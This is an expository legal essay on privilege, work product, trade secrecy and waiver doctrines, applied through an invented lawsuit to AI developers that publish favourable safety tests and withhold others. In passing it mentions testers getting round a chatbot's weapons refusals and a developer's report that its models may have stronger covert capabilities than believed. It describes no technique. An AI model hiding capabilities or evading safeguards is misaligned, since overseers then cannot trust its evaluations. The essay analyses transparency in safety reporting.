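# Selective-waiver and sword-and-shield doctrines as models for AI confidentiality claims

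## What do privilege, trade secrecy and waiver mean?

An AI developer releases a chatbot and publishes the result of a safety test in which the model refused every request for help making a biological weapon. The developer also ran other tests of the same safeguard, in which testers tried various tricks to get around the refusals, but it calls those results confidential. Nobody outside the company can tell whether the tricks worked. Should publishing the first result weaken the developer's claim to withhold the others?

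In American courts, a litigant may refuse to hand over certain confidential communications, chiefly those with a lawyer. This right is called a privilege. Some litigants want to show the judge a helpful document and withhold the rest. Courts respond with the sword-and-shield rule, or fairness principle, under which a party may not rely on protected material and also use the protection to block scrutiny of it. In *Bittaker v. Woodford* (2003), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, traced the rule back to at least 1888. A party that breaks the rule loses some of its protection, and this loss is called a waiver.

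Whether anything similar could govern AI developers depends partly on what they publish and on what grounds they keep the rest back.

### What developers publish

Public evidence about the safety of advanced AI models includes test results, incident records, and analyses of how dangerous a model is or how well its safeguards work. Much of it comes from the developers, in three kinds of document.

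A safety framework is a developer's standing policy on which dangerous capabilities would call for extra precautions and what precautions it plans to take. One example is the *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. One threshold in the policy covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. Anthropic's planned precautions for such models include automated filters, access controls and rewards for people who report ways around the safeguards. Anthropic describes the framework as voluntary.

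A developer usually publishes a system card when it releases a model. The card describes the tests the developer ran on that model and the conclusions it drew, which are not always favorable. In the cards for Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic acknowledged that it was increasingly difficult to rule out with confidence that its models had crossed one of the framework's thresholds, although it judged that Opus 4.6 had not.

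A risk report is closer to an argument. Anthropic's framework requires the company to explain in these reports how a model's capabilities, the specific ways it might cause harm and the precautions in place fit together, and then to assess the overall risk. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is organized around numbered claims, including that the expected harm from known misalignment (a model acting on aims its developer did not intend) is low. One limitation it lists is that models may have stronger covert capabilities than Anthropic believes.

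Anthropic redacts specific passages from its risk reports before publishing them. It says this protects sensitive details about, for example, training methods and the organisations it works with. It called the sabotage risk report it released for Claude Opus 4.6 the "external-facing version", which implies that a different internal version exists. Readers of such a document know that something is missing, but they have to rely on the developer to say what kind of information it is.

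### The grounds for withholding

Unless a statute, a contract or a court order requires disclosure, a developer can decline to publish material without any legal protection. Protection matters once somebody with legal power demands the material, as does a stated reason once the public starts asking. Four grounds for withholding come up, and they differ a good deal in strength.

**Attorney-client privilege** covers confidential communications between a client and a lawyer for the purpose of legal advice. It belongs to the client, which can be a company. The leading example is the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981). Accountants had discovered that a foreign subsidiary of Upjohn, a drug manufacturer, had made payments to or for the benefit of government officials. The company's lawyers sent a questionnaire to its foreign managers and interviewed them and other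 staff. The tax authorities demanded the answers, but the Court held that the privilege covered them, including those from employees well below senior management. It reasoned that a lawyer can give sound advice only if the client speaks fully and frankly, and that the people in a company who know the facts are often not the people in charge.

The Court also said that the privilege protects the communication but not the underlying facts, so the government remained free to question the same employees about the payments. Likewise, if an AI engineer writes to the company's lawyer that a safeguard failed, the message is privileged, but the other side can still ask the engineer whether the safeguard failed. A developer also can't make an ordinary test log privileged by sending a copy to its legal department.

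A company holds the power to give up its privilege. Employees who confided in its lawyers cannot object, as Emery points out in *The Death of Selective Waiver* (2009). According to McNally in *Revitalizing Selective Waiver* (2005), almost any disclosure to an outsider ends the privilege, unless the outsider shares a common interest in the litigation.

**Work product** is material prepared for litigation, such as a lawyer's notes of an interview with a witness. Both the litigant and its lawyer can assert the protection, which lets lawyers prepare a case in some privacy. The U.S. Supreme Court warned that without it, lawyers would write down much less. An opponent can sometimes overcome the protection by showing that it substantially needs the material and can't get the equivalent without undue hardship. Even then, the judge must protect the lawyer's own impressions and theories of the case.

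Work-product protection is harder to waive than attorney-client privilege. Its purpose is to keep material from an adversary, so a litigant can show the material to an ally without losing the protection. Under the usual test, as Emery describes it, a litigant waives the protection by disclosing the material in a way that is inconsistent with keeping it from an opponent, or that substantially increases an opponent's chance of getting it.

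An AI company that runs a test because a customer has threatened to sue might well claim work product protection for the results. If it ran the same test as a routine step before release, it would have trouble describing the test as preparation for a lawsuit. Most of the tests behind a system card are presumably routine, so developers who want to justify withholding them need a basis other than the protections for lawyers' work.

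**Trade secrecy** is the obvious candidate. Under the U.S. Code's *§1839. Definitions* (2021), almost any business, scientific or technical information can be a trade secret if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret. It must also have independent economic value, actual or potential, because others who could profit from it do not know it and cannot readily find it out by proper means. The owner is whoever has rightful title to the information or a licence in it. A method of testing safeguards could qualify, since a competitor might save months of work by copying it.

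Trade secret law protects a business against misappropriation, which covers theft, bribery, espionage and breaches of a duty of secrecy. A rival that obtains the same information by reverse engineering or its own research has not misappropriated it. Trade secrecy does not by itself excuse the owner from producing evidence that a court orders. Owners lose the protection when the information is no longer secret or when they stop guarding it. The Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction, *23.16 Trade Secret—Defined (18 U.S.C. § 1839(3))*, lists as its first requirement that the information be "actually secret".

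**Information hazard** is a term from philosophy, and no statute or court recognizes it as a right to withhold information. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines it as a risk arising from the spread, or potential spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The paper describes several forms, including data hazards, which come from specifics such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, and idea hazards, which come from a general idea that a capable person could work out alone. In AI testing, a transcript in which a chatbot gives working instructions for a weapon would be a data hazard, and a one-line description of the trick that produced those instructions could be an idea hazard.

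Nobody holds an information hazard the way a client holds a privilege. Anyone can cite one as a reason for silence, and the strength of that reason depends on the facts behind it. A trade secret is lost once everybody knows it, but a dangerous fact may stay dangerous after publication. Bostrom also describes an attention hazard, in which pointing to material that is already public raises the risk by showing an adversary with countless options which ones deserve effort.

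Bostrom's full list of information hazards includes lost intellectual property and embarrassment. A company that cites "information hazards" without saying more could therefore mean a danger to the public or to itself. From here on, the term means only the risk that true information will help someone cause harm if it spreads.

### One file of ten documents

Waiver comes in several forms, and people often confuse them. An invented file helps to keep them apart.

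Suppose a business customer of the chatbot's developer decides the weapons safeguard does not work as advertised and sues in federal court. To advise the company, the developer's chief lawyer asks staff for confidential written accounts. The file comes to contain ten documents, all privileged. Document 1 is an engineer's account of the test that the model passed. Documents 2 to 4 are accounts of tests in which people got round the same safeguard. Documents 5 to 7 deal with an old billing dispute with the customer. Documents 8 to 10 contain the lawyers' pre-launch advice on whether the company could lawfully advertise the safeguard as it did.

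*Waiver of the document disclosed.* If the company sends document 1 to a journalist, it can no longer claim the privilege for that document, and the customer can obtain it too. The Ninth Circuit calls this an express waiver, even though the company need not mention waiver or intend it. Giving the document to an outsider is enough, and sometimes a careless disclosure counts. The waiver does not necessarily extend to other documents.

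*Subject-matter waiver.* Now the company's lawyers put document 1 before the judge as proof that the safeguard works. Documents 2 to 4 concern the same safeguard, and without them the judge would get what a passage quoted by McNally calls a "misleadingly one-sided" picture. The waiver can then extend to those undisclosed documents, subject to conditions that Congress set in Rule 502 of the Federal Rules of Evidence through *Public Law 110–322* (2008). It does not extend to the billing papers, and probably not to the legal advice in documents 8 to 10, though the customer's lawyers would argue that advice about advertising a safeguard is on the same subject. The answer depends largely on how broadly a judge describes the subject.

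*At-issue waiver.* This time the company shows nobody the documents, but argues in its defence that it honestly believed its advertising was lawful because its lawyers had said so. The customer cannot contest that claim without reading documents 8 to 10, and the company has put them at issue by making the argument.

As the Ninth Circuit explained, the court gives the holder a choice between producing the material needed to test the claim and dropping the claim to keep the material private. In *Bittaker*, a prisoner on death row claimed that his trial lawyers had represented him badly. He had to disclose his communications with them so that the state could respond, but the court limited the waiver to that proceeding, reasoning that a waiver should be no broader than fairness requires. By the same logic, the company's choice covers only its lawyers' advice on the advertising, not the engineers'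 accounts of the tests.

*Selective waiver.* Finally, suppose a federal agency starts investigating the same advertising. The company gives the agency all ten documents in the hope of lenient treatment, and the customer asks for copies. Under the doctrine of selective waiver, the company could still refuse, because showing privileged documents to the agency would leave the privilege intact against everyone else. Most courts have rejected the doctrine. They would hold that the company has given up its attorney-client privilege in all ten documents and that the customer can read them.

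### Who may see, and which documents

Selective waiver concerns who may see a document, while selective disclosure concerns which documents a company shows. The company that gave its whole file to the agency was choosing its audience. The developer that published one successful test and withheld the related results from everyone was choosing what to show.

Legal writing does not always distinguish these terms. McNally notes that older works use "limited waiver" for selective waiver, and cites an appeals court's warning that the phrase can mean either selective waiver or partial waiver. Partial waiver lets a client who has revealed part of a privileged communication keep the rest privileged. Dostart's law review article *Selective Disclosure* (2006) is about selective waiver, but here "selective disclosure" means publishing favourable evidence while withholding related evidence, which can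 happen whether or not any privilege exists.

A developer might give a government testing body its complete results in confidence and also publish a version with the worst ones removed. Someone could object to the omissions and want the public to see more documents, or object to the private arrangement and want more people to see what the testing body saw. A developer that expects its confidential results to be shared more widely may show the testing body less.

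Publishing one test while keeping related tests confidential raises only the objection about missing documents, so the closest legal rule is subject-matter waiver. The comparison is imperfect because the developer made its claim to the public, and no judge will review the documents it withheld.

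## When does disclosing part of a protected file open the rest?

A party that shows its opponent one privileged document normally loses protection for that document and keeps it for the others. Federal judges order the party to disclose more mainly when it has used the document to support its case and the opponent cannot answer properly without seeing the related material. This became the general federal rule only in 2008, in a change made mainly to reduce costs.

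### Why the rule became narrow

Some courts used to be much stricter, and even an accidental disclosure could open all the privileged communications on the same subject, according to the law firm McGuireWoods (2012). In *In re Sealed Case* (1989), the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, wrote that a client who wanted confidentiality had to guard its communications with lawyers like jewels. The court held that a company that had disclosed privileged documents by mistake had also lost the privilege for related communications.

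Lawyers responded by checking every file for privileged material during discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must give the other relevant documents. One mistaken disclosure might end protection for everything on the same subject, in that case and in others. E-mail greatly increased the work. The judiciary's Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2006) cited a case in which checking e-mail for protected material would have taken months and cost one defendant $120,000 and another $247,000. The committee noted that much of this effort went into protecting documents that their owners did not care about.

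The committee drafted a new rule, and Congress enacted a revised version in 2008, without a bracketed provision on selective waiver that had appeared in the draft. Part (a) of the Federal Rules of Evidence's *Rule 502. Attorney-Client Privilege and Work Product; Limitations on Waiver* applies when a party discloses protected material in a federal proceeding or to a federal agency and so waives the protection for it. The waiver extends to undisclosed material only if three conditions hold:

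1. The waiver is intentional.
2. The disclosed and undisclosed material concern the same subject matter.
3. They "ought in fairness to be considered together".

In its explanatory note, the committee rejected the result in *In re Sealed Case*. It reserved subject-matter waiver for "unusual situations" in which a party would otherwise present evidence selectively and misleadingly, to its opponent's disadvantage. If such waiver were common, lawyers would again have to read every document before producing it.

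The rule covers only attorney-client privilege and work product, and only waivers that result from disclosure. Judge-made law governs the rest, including at-issue waiver. It also governs the effect of publishing a document in a newspaper or on a company website, since neither is a federal proceeding or agency.

### The three conditions

**Intentional waiver.** The committee's 2006 draft did not require the waiver to be intentional. Members added that condition later, after debating whether a party had to intend to disclose the material or to give up the privilege. Bloomberg Law's *The Demise of Subject Matter Waiver* (2013) recounts that they chose intent to give up the privilege, which is harder to prove.

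In practice, most judges presume that a party that deliberately disclosed a document also meant to waive the protection, unless credible evidence shows that it did not know what the document contained. In one case, the court inferred an intentional waiver because the Federal Bureau of Prisons had disclosed a privileged memorandum about a prisoner in solitary confinement, discussed it with his lawyers and decided not to ask for it back. In another, a plaintiff produced an e-mail exchange with her sister without her lawyer realising that the sister was also a lawyer. The court found no intentional waiver, noting that the plaintiff did not plan to use the exchange.

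Under the rule, an accidental disclosure never waives protection for undisclosed material on the same subject. It also doesn't waive protection for the disclosed document itself if the owner took reasonable care beforehand and acted promptly to correct the mistake.

The rule does not define "same subject matter." In *McCullough v. Hanley* (2019), Judge Iain Johnston surveyed the decisions and found that most courts read the phrase narrowly. His opinion, described in the Presnell on Privileges legal blog post *This is a "Big Deal"*, also corrected the lawyers on both sides, who had compared the subjects of two criminal cases in the plaintiff's past. The rule calls for comparing the privileged material already disclosed with the privileged material still withheld.

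In two decisions in Bloomberg Law's survey, courts opened other material on the same subject as the disclosed document but refused to go further. After an insurer voluntarily produced a privileged document about its investigation of the weather behind a claim, the court opened the author's other communications about that investigation, but not his communications on other topics. In a dispute between an airline pilots' union and the federal pension insurer, the court opened material on the same topics as a disclosed report, but rejected the union's request for anything "related to" the report's subject.

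In the invented lawsuit over the chatbot's weapons safeguard, the customer would define the subject as "the safeguard", and the company would prefer "the test described in document 1". Under the company's definition, the accounts of failed tests in documents 2 to 4 would stay protected even if the other two conditions were met.

Rule 502(a) takes the words "ought in fairness" from Rule 106, the rule of completeness. If one party introduces part of a letter at trial, Rule 106 lets the opponent require that any other part, or any other statement, that in fairness belongs with it be introduced immediately, before a misleading impression can set in. The opponent often has the whole letter already. Rule 502(a) applies the same principle to papers the opponent has never seen, which makes it a much more intrusive remedy.

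Selecting evidence does not by itself make a presentation unfair under either rule, since every lawyer picks the evidence that helps their case. In its draft note, the Advisory Committee cited a 1996 appeals court decision that kept out additional evidence under Rule 106 because the original presentation, "while selective, was not misleading or unfair".

Most courts therefore ask what the party did with the disclosed material. In *McCullough*, the plaintiff was suing over a vacated murder conviction. He let his former defence lawyers describe some of their conversations with him, and the defendants demanded disclosure of others. Johnston found that the waiver was intentional and that the disclosed and undisclosed conversations shared some subject matter. But he saw no unfairness, because the lawyers had spoken in a pre-trial deposition and the plaintiff had not used their answers to influence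 the court. Johnston barred him from using the answers at trial and warned that doing so would reopen the question.

Other courts have reached similar results. One found no unfairness when the government had cited its consultants' work only in passing and in hedged language. Another refused to extend a waiver because the disclosed statement hurt the party that had disclosed it. But in a California case, the court ordered defendants who had produced redacted investigative reports to produce the redacted sections, which supplied context for the rest.

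In *Bear Republic Brewing v. Central City Brewing* (2011), one Massachusetts court departed from the majority approach. It noted that the phrase "selective, misleading, and unfair" appears only in the committee's note, and held that an intentional waiver could extend to related material even without a misleading disclosure. The court was right that the note is not law, but the word "fairness" in the rule must still have some meaning. When Congress passed the rule, it also said it was concerned with a party's "strategic use" of privileged material. Bloomberg Law's survey calls the decision an outlier.

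### Relying on a lawyer's advice

Since Rule 502 does not cover at-issue waiver, judges have had to work out for themselves which defences put a lawyer's advice at issue.

The leading case is the prosecution of investor Paul Bilzerian. In 1985 he raised $9 million from other people to buy shares in Cluett, a clothing company, promising to share the profits and cover any losses. Large shareholders must describe their stakes in a public filing called a Schedule 13D. In his, he said he had bought the shares with "personal funds", as the appeals court recounted in *U.S. v. Bilzerian* (1991).

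At his fraud trial, Bilzerian wanted to tell the jury that he had believed his conduct was lawful. The judge ruled that if he did, prosecutors could question him about his lawyers' advice. The Los Angeles Times' *Prosecution Could Bring Bilzerian Lawyers to Stand* reports that the ruling came after he had testified for about 90 minutes, and that his lawyers asked for a recess to consider cutting their questions short. The Second Circuit, the appeals court that covers New York, upheld the ruling. If Bilzerian told the jury that he thought he was obeying the law, his conversations with his lawyers were the obvious evidence of what he knew. He could still deny that he had intended to commit a crime, as long as he did not claim to have thought his conduct was legal.

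Bilzerian had not offered his lawyers' advice as evidence, and defendants still try to distinguish claiming good faith from claiming reliance on counsel. Elon Musk tried this in a suit by an Oklahoma firefighters' pension fund, which accuses him of buying Twitter shares without disclosing his stake on time. He and his co-defendants planned to argue that after first consulting lawyers on April 1, 2022, they believed in good faith that their conduct was lawful, and they promised not to rely on what the lawyers had said. As *The Implied Waiver Doctrine and the Good Faith Defense* (Spiro and Harwood, 2025) explains, Magistrate Judge Gabriel Gorenstein ruled in October 2025 that the argument would still waive the privilege. He barred the argument because the defendants preferred to keep the privilege.

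*Chevron v. Pennzoil* concerned another Schedule 13D, and the Ninth Circuit's decision separates two easily confused routes to waiver. Pennzoil, an oil company, had spent about $2.1 billion of a legal settlement on Chevron shares and stated in its filing that it had no plans to change Chevron's board. Chevron sued, claiming the statement was misleading. Pennzoil hoped to defer more than $800 million in tax on the settlement, and Chevron's tax expert thought Pennzoil would need a board seat to do so. Pennzoil replied that its tax position was reasonable because it was based on its tax lawyers' advice, but it refused to produce that advice.

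In *Chevron Corporation v. Pennzoil Company*, Schroeder (1992), writing for the court, held that by showing an outside auditor two legal memoranda on subsidiary tax issues, Pennzoil had waived privilege for those memoranda but for nothing else about the tax deferral. Chevron succeeded with its second argument, that Pennzoil was relying on legal advice to defend its filing. Pennzoil therefore lost the privilege for the tax advice behind that defence, because Chevron needed the advice to refute it.

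Patent cases give the most detailed answer to how much of the lawyers' file such a defence opens, because companies accused of deliberately infringing a patent often reply that their lawyers had told them their conduct was lawful. In *In re EchoStar* (2006), TiVo, the maker of digital video recorders, had sued the satellite television company EchoStar. EchoStar relied on advice from its in-house lawyers and wanted to withhold what an outside firm had told it. The Federal Circuit, which hears patent appeals, held that relying on one lawyer's advice also opens communications with other lawyers on the same subject. Otherwise a company could ask several lawyers and reveal only the most reassuring answer.

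The court protected working papers containing analysis that the lawyers never sent to EchoStar, because that analysis could not show what EchoStar believed. But it ordered disclosure of internal notes recording what the lawyers had told the company, with the legal analysis redacted.

A year later, in *In re Seagate*, the same court limited the waiver further. Seagate had answered a charge of deliberate patent infringement with written opinions from an outside lawyer, and its opponents also wanted its trial lawyers' advice. The full court ruled that relying on the opinions generally did not waive protection for that advice, though it left room for exceptions where a party or its lawyers had used trickery. It reasoned that a lawyer who gives an opinion on a patent helps the client decide what to sell, while a trial lawyer works out how to win the case, and that deliberate infringement usually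 depends on what the company believed before the lawsuit. In 2016 the U.S. Supreme Court rejected *Seagate*'s test for deliberate infringement but did not address the waiver ruling.

By this reasoning, if the chatbot's developer relied on the advice in documents 8 to 10, it would also have to disclose any other legal advice it had received before launch about the advertising. Its trial lawyers' advice on fighting the customer's lawsuit would normally stay protected.

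### Mentioning a document without showing it

Companies often cite a private document as support without quoting it. The Ninth Circuit considered one such citation, in a footnote, in *United States v. Sanmina Corp* (2020). Sanmina had claimed a $503 million tax deduction for worthless shares in a Swiss subsidiary and supported it by giving the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) a 102-page valuation report by the law firm DLA Piper. A footnote on page 56 listed two memoranda by Sanmina's in-house lawyers among the documents behind one of the report's assumptions. The IRS demanded the memoranda.

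Sanmina's memoranda were both privileged communications and work product, so the IRS had to overcome both protections. Sanmina had already waived attorney-client privilege by giving the memoranda to DLA Piper for a valuation rather than legal advice. Work-product protection survived that disclosure because DLA Piper was not an opponent. But Sanmina then gave the IRS, which was an opponent, a report that cited the memoranda as part of its basis. The court found this inconsistent with keeping the memoranda secret and held that Sanmina had implicitly waived work-product protection.

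The court then asked how much the IRS needed. Quoting its earlier decision in *Bittaker*, it said a waiver must be "closely tailored" to the needs of the opposing party. It doubted that Sanmina had gained much advantage. The IRS did not have to believe the valuation report, and could disallow the deduction if the company failed to prove its case. Sanmina had also produced the underlying business documents. So the court opened only the factual parts of the memoranda on which the report relied and left the lawyers' opinions protected. The lower court would have opened both memoranda in full.

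A party that relies less heavily on a protected file may not have to disclose any more of it. In *In re Kellogg Brown & Root* (2015), a former employee accused the military contractor KBR of defrauding the government through inflated costs and kickbacks in wartime Iraq. KBR's internal investigation of the matter was privileged. When KBR asked the judge to decide the case without a trial, it noted that it reports violations to the government when an investigation finds reasonable grounds to believe they occurred. It added that it had investigated these allegations and made no report.

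The trial judge thought KBR was obviously inviting the court to conclude that its investigators had found nothing, which in his view put their findings at issue. The D.C. Circuit overruled him. KBR had described the investigation as background, without stating its findings or basing any request on them. The implied conclusion also could not properly have helped KBR, because a judge deciding whether to rule without a trial must draw inferences against the party that asked for that ruling.

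The court also rejected the employee's argument that KBR's witness had waived protection by reading the investigation files before his deposition. The employee himself had listed the investigation as a deposition topic. If reading the files to prepare for that topic waived protection, any opponent could remove the protection from an internal investigation by asking about it.

Sanmina and KBR each mentioned a document and withheld it, but Sanmina asked the tax authorities to accept a figure that rested partly on the memoranda, while KBR asked for nothing that depended on its investigators' conclusions. I find the trial judge's reading of KBR's hint quite natural, and a newspaper reader might well have drawn the same inference. The appeals court's decision, though, relied on a judge knowing not to draw it.

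OpenAI disclosed even less in a recent case. It had deleted two datasets of books and gave "non-use" as the reason, while claiming privilege over its communications about the deletion. In November 2025, a magistrate judge found that OpenAI had waived privilege. The law firm Sterne Kessler reports that she did so partly because she considered "non-use" a privileged reason that OpenAI had voluntarily revealed. Stein (2026) reversed her in *Opinion & Order*, holding that OpenAI had not disclosed any privileged material.

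### Disclosure outside court

A misleading selection can also appear in a book. After Claus von Bulow's wife fell into an irreversible coma, a jury convicted him of trying to murder her with insulin injections. An appeals court reversed the convictions, and a second jury acquitted him. His lawyer, Alan Dershowitz, then published *Reversal of Fortune*, an account of the defence that described some of their private conversations. Von Bulow had encouraged the project and helped promote it on television and radio. Meanwhile, his wife's children from an earlier marriage had sued him on her behalf over the same events, and their lawyers asked for the rest of the conversations.

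The trial judge agreed with them. He reasoned that the parties to a famous case also argue it in public, and that von Bulow should not use privileged information as a sword there and then invoke the privilege in court. His order covered 13 subjects and extended to conversations with all of von Bulow's defence lawyers.

The Second Circuit vacated the order. Cardamone (1987) explained in *In Re Claus Von Bulow* that von Bulow had given up the privilege for the passages in the book, since nobody can make a published conversation confidential again. But the fairness principle, which protects an opponent and a court from misleading evidence, did not apply because von Bulow had not used the book as evidence. Cardamone accepted that public disclosures may be "one-sided" or "misleading", but in his view they caused no legal harm until the privilege holder put them at issue in the lawsuit. In a footnote,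 he left the children's lawyers free to return if von Bulow's claim of privilege misled or harmed them at trial.

Four years later the same judge wrote the Second Circuit's opinion in *Bilzerian*. The two rulings are consistent because Bilzerian wanted to persuade a jury, while von Bulow had so far addressed only the public. McGuireWoods reported in 2012 that most courts had adopted the *von Bulow* approach.

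This precedent is the most favourable to an AI developer that publishes its best test results, and the most awkward for anyone who wants to borrow waiver law. The trial judge's argument about a sword used on the public describes selective disclosure almost exactly, but the appeals court rejected it as a ground for opening the rest of the file. If the developer published document 1 on its website, documents 2 to 4 would stay closed unless it later relied on document 1 against the customer.

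### Test results in a complaint

Courts still find broad waivers when a party relies on part of a protected file and withholds the rest. In *Fresh Air for the Eastside v. Waste Management* (July 2025), an advocacy group and 94 individuals had sued over smells from a landfill in New York State. Their lawyers had hired an expert, Mary Holvey, to sample the air in January 2018. The plaintiffs quoted her findings in their complaint and in written answers to the defendants' questions, but withheld 115 other documents, including e-mails between her and their lawyers.

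The plaintiffs argued that they had revealed only facts, which anybody with the right equipment could have gathered. The court read a sample of the e-mails in private and disagreed, because the strength of the smell depended on the wind and the time of day, Waste Management had not known when Holvey would take her samples, and nobody could now repeat the sampling. According to Berman's *Court Finds Subject Matter Waiver in Expert Communications Under Fed.R.Evid. 502(a)*, one e-mail that the plaintiffs had produced by accident added to the court's concern. It discussed equipment that tested for half an hour, while Holvey's report referred to a one-hour standard.

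The court found all three conditions satisfied. It ordered the plaintiffs to produce everything about when, where and how Holvey did the January 2018 testing, and her analysis of it, including her communications with the lawyers on that subject. Berman, a litigator, thinks quoting an expert in a complaint should not be enough by itself, and that the order should have protected the lawyers' impressions. I agree with him about the impressions, because Waste Management could have checked the testing without them.

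The case closely resembles a dispute over safety tests. Someone who reads that a chatbot passed a test also needs to know how many attempts the testers made, which tricks they tried and which version of the model they used. Similar questions have arisen in *Concord v. Anthropic* about actual tests of an AI model.

### How far the waiver reaches

After finding a waiver, a court must still decide how many documents to open. Courts have no fixed formula for this, but several considerations recur.

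How much a disclosure opens depends partly on how the party used the material. A party that shows a document only to the opposing lawyers, early in a case, risks a narrower waiver than one that puts it before the judge. The Ninth Circuit limited a waiver for these reasons in *Weil v. Investment/Indicators* (1981), where the opponent could not show that the disclosure had harmed it. When a party does rely on protected material, the waiver tends to cover the matters the party addressed. In *United States v. Nobles* (1975), a defendant called his investigator as a witness, and the Supreme Court held that this waived protection for the investigator's report on the matters covered by the investigator's testimony.

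The answer depends partly on whether the opponent has another way to check. Waste Management could not go back to January 2018 to check, but the IRS already had Sanmina's business records and employed its own lawyers to analyse them.

Courts order disclosure of factual work product far more readily than of a lawyer's theories about a case, even though the text of Rule 502(a) does not distinguish between them. In a 1988 case, another appeals court held that the defence contractor Martin Marietta's disclosure to the government cost it protection for its non-opinion work product on the same subject, but not for its lawyers' opinions. Lawyers' opinions are harder to withhold when a party's defence is that it believed them, as Pennzoil found.

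Judges often read the disputed documents in private before they decide, as the court did in *Fresh Air*. They can then order a party to produce a few passages and redact the rest.

A party can also keep the rest of its file protected by giving up its use of the material in time, as Musk and his co-defendants did. If the chatbot's developer stopped relying on document 1, the customer would have a much weaker claim to documents 2 to 4.

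## Can a company show protected material to a regulator and keep it from everyone else?

A company that shows its lawyers' advice to a regulator usually cannot keep it from everyone else. By 2012, ten federal appeals courts had refused to let companies show privileged documents to the government and withhold them from private opponents, and only one had allowed it. Work product sometimes stays protected after such a disclosure, and trade secrets usually do. An AI developer that shares files with a government tester or a private evaluator therefore needs to know which protection each document has.

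### The court that accepted selective waiver

In the mid-1970s, a fight over control of the copper seller Diversified Industries revealed signs of a slush fund for bribing other businesses' purchasing agents, according to OpenJurist's *Diversified Industries Inc v. H Meredith*. The board hired a law firm to investigate. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, subpoenaed the firm's report, and Diversified handed it over. Weatherhead, a customer whose buyers had allegedly taken bribes, then sued Diversified and asked for the report too.

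In 1978 the Eighth Circuit, which covers several midwestern states, let Diversified refuse to hand over the report. It held that giving the report to the SEC in a separate, nonpublic investigation was only a "limited waiver". As Emery explains, the court worried that companies would otherwise stop hiring independent lawyers to look into wrongdoing, which would hurt shareholders and customers.

Regulators liked selective waiver. The SEC's general counsel, Brian Cartwright, wrote in 2007 that privileged material had saved the agency time and money in more than 100 significant investigations over ten years. In one accounting case, the company's investigators spent almost 50,000 hours, reviewed nearly two million pages and interviewed more than 120 people, and the SEC could build on their work. Cartwright thought companies often withheld material because they feared private lawsuits.

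Supporters also argue that selective waiver leaves private plaintiffs no worse off. Without it, they say, the company would have withheld the report from the agency too, and the plaintiffs still would not have seen it. This argument holds only for companies that would in fact have withheld the report.

### Why the other courts refused

In *Permian* (1981), the D.C. Circuit held that Occidental Petroleum had lost the attorney-client privilege for documents it showed the SEC in confidence. Occidental was trying to take over another company, Mead, and shared the documents because it wanted the SEC to clear its paperwork quickly. The Department of Energy, which was investigating an Occidental subsidiary, Permian, asked the SEC for the same documents. The court said a client could not "pick and choose" among its opponents, disclosing documents to some and withholding them from others. Three years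 later, the same court said that selective waiver would give a company a "double advantage" of lenient treatment from the agency and secrecy against everyone else.

The Third Circuit reached the same result in *Westinghouse* (1991) but was not persuaded by the fairness argument. It relied on the purpose of the privilege, which is to let clients speak frankly to their lawyers, whereas selective waiver encourages them to speak frankly to the government. It also observed that Westinghouse had cooperated with investigators without expecting selective waiver to protect it. Mondaq's *US Ninth Circuit Rejects Selective Waiver of the Attorney Client Privilege* describes the majority view that selective waiver amounts to a different privilege, which Congress should create if anyone does.

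In *Columbia/HCA* (2002), a hospital company had given privileged material to the Justice Department. The Sixth Circuit thought the government should not help a company hide misconduct by promising it confidentiality. Judge Danny Boggs dissented, stressing the public interest in easier investigations.

In *Qwest* (2006), a telephone company gave the Justice Department and the SEC 220,000 privileged pages under written confidentiality agreements, and withheld many others. When private plaintiffs sought the disclosed pages, the Tenth Circuit ruled for them. The agreements left the agencies largely free to use the documents and pass them on. The judges also feared that employees would say less to company lawyers if they expected the notes to reach the government. Qwest sought selective waiver after choosing which documents to disclose, and critics of AI safety reports worry about that kind of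 selection.

The most recent of these cases involved Marc Toberoff, a lawyer and business adviser to the heirs of Superman's creators, rather than a corporate suspect. According to Willamette Law Online's *In re Pacific Pictures* (2012), one of his employees sent documents to DC Comics, the heirs' opponent. Toberoff asked federal prosecutors to investigate the employee and gave them the documents in response to a grand jury subpoena. The prosecutors promised not to pass the documents to private parties unless the law required it. DC Comics then demanded everything the prosecutors had received, and the Ninth Circuit agreed that Toberoff had waived the privilege.

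*Court Rejects Selective Waiver Doctrine for Privileged Materials* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2012) lists nine circuits besides the Ninth that had already rejected the doctrine. The Ninth Circuit's decision binds federal courts in California, where several leading AI developers are based. It also suggests that a developer cannot expect better treatment for approaching the government voluntarily when it was not under suspicion.

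### Work product and confidentiality agreements

Companies have had more success keeping work-product protection, because they lose it mainly by showing material to an opponent. In *Permian*, the D.C. Circuit let Occidental keep that protection for some of the documents that had lost their attorney-client privilege, because the trial judge had found that the SEC agreed to keep them confidential.

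The Second Circuit left a similar opening in *In re Steinhardt Partners* (1993). An investment firm under investigation had voluntarily given the SEC material its lawyers had prepared, without an express agreement that the agency would keep it confidential. The court treated the SEC as an opponent and found a waiver, but it declined to adopt a rule for every disclosure to the government. It left room for cases in which the company and the agency shared an interest in developing legal theories or the agency had expressly agreed to confidentiality.

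Some judges have gone further and accepted selective waiver of attorney-client privilege too, if the government has promised confidentiality. New York Legal Ethics Reporter's *SEC & Limited Waiver of Attorney-Client Privilege* treats this as a middle position between the Eighth Circuit's and the majority's. An early example is *Teachers Ins., Etc. v. Shamrock Broadcasting Co* (1981), from a federal trial court in New York. The plaintiff, a pension insurer, lost the privilege after giving documents to the SEC without expressly claiming confidentiality.

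A confidentiality agreement is a weak guarantee because its effect depends on the court. The drug distributor McKesson gave the SEC reports of an internal investigation under such an agreement and then faced shareholder suits in several states. Courts in California and Georgia allowed full disclosure of the reports, while Delaware's courts protected the work product.

Whether a company waives protection can depend more on who receives the material than on a promise to keep it confidential. In *United States v. AT&T* (1980), the telephone company MCI had given its work product to the government. Both were suing AT&T, so the D.C. Circuit treated them as allies and found no waiver. In a 1997 case, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had shown material to the military's contract auditors, and the tax authorities later sought it. The First Circuit found that the university had waived its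 work-product protection because the auditors could end up in a dispute with it over its bills.

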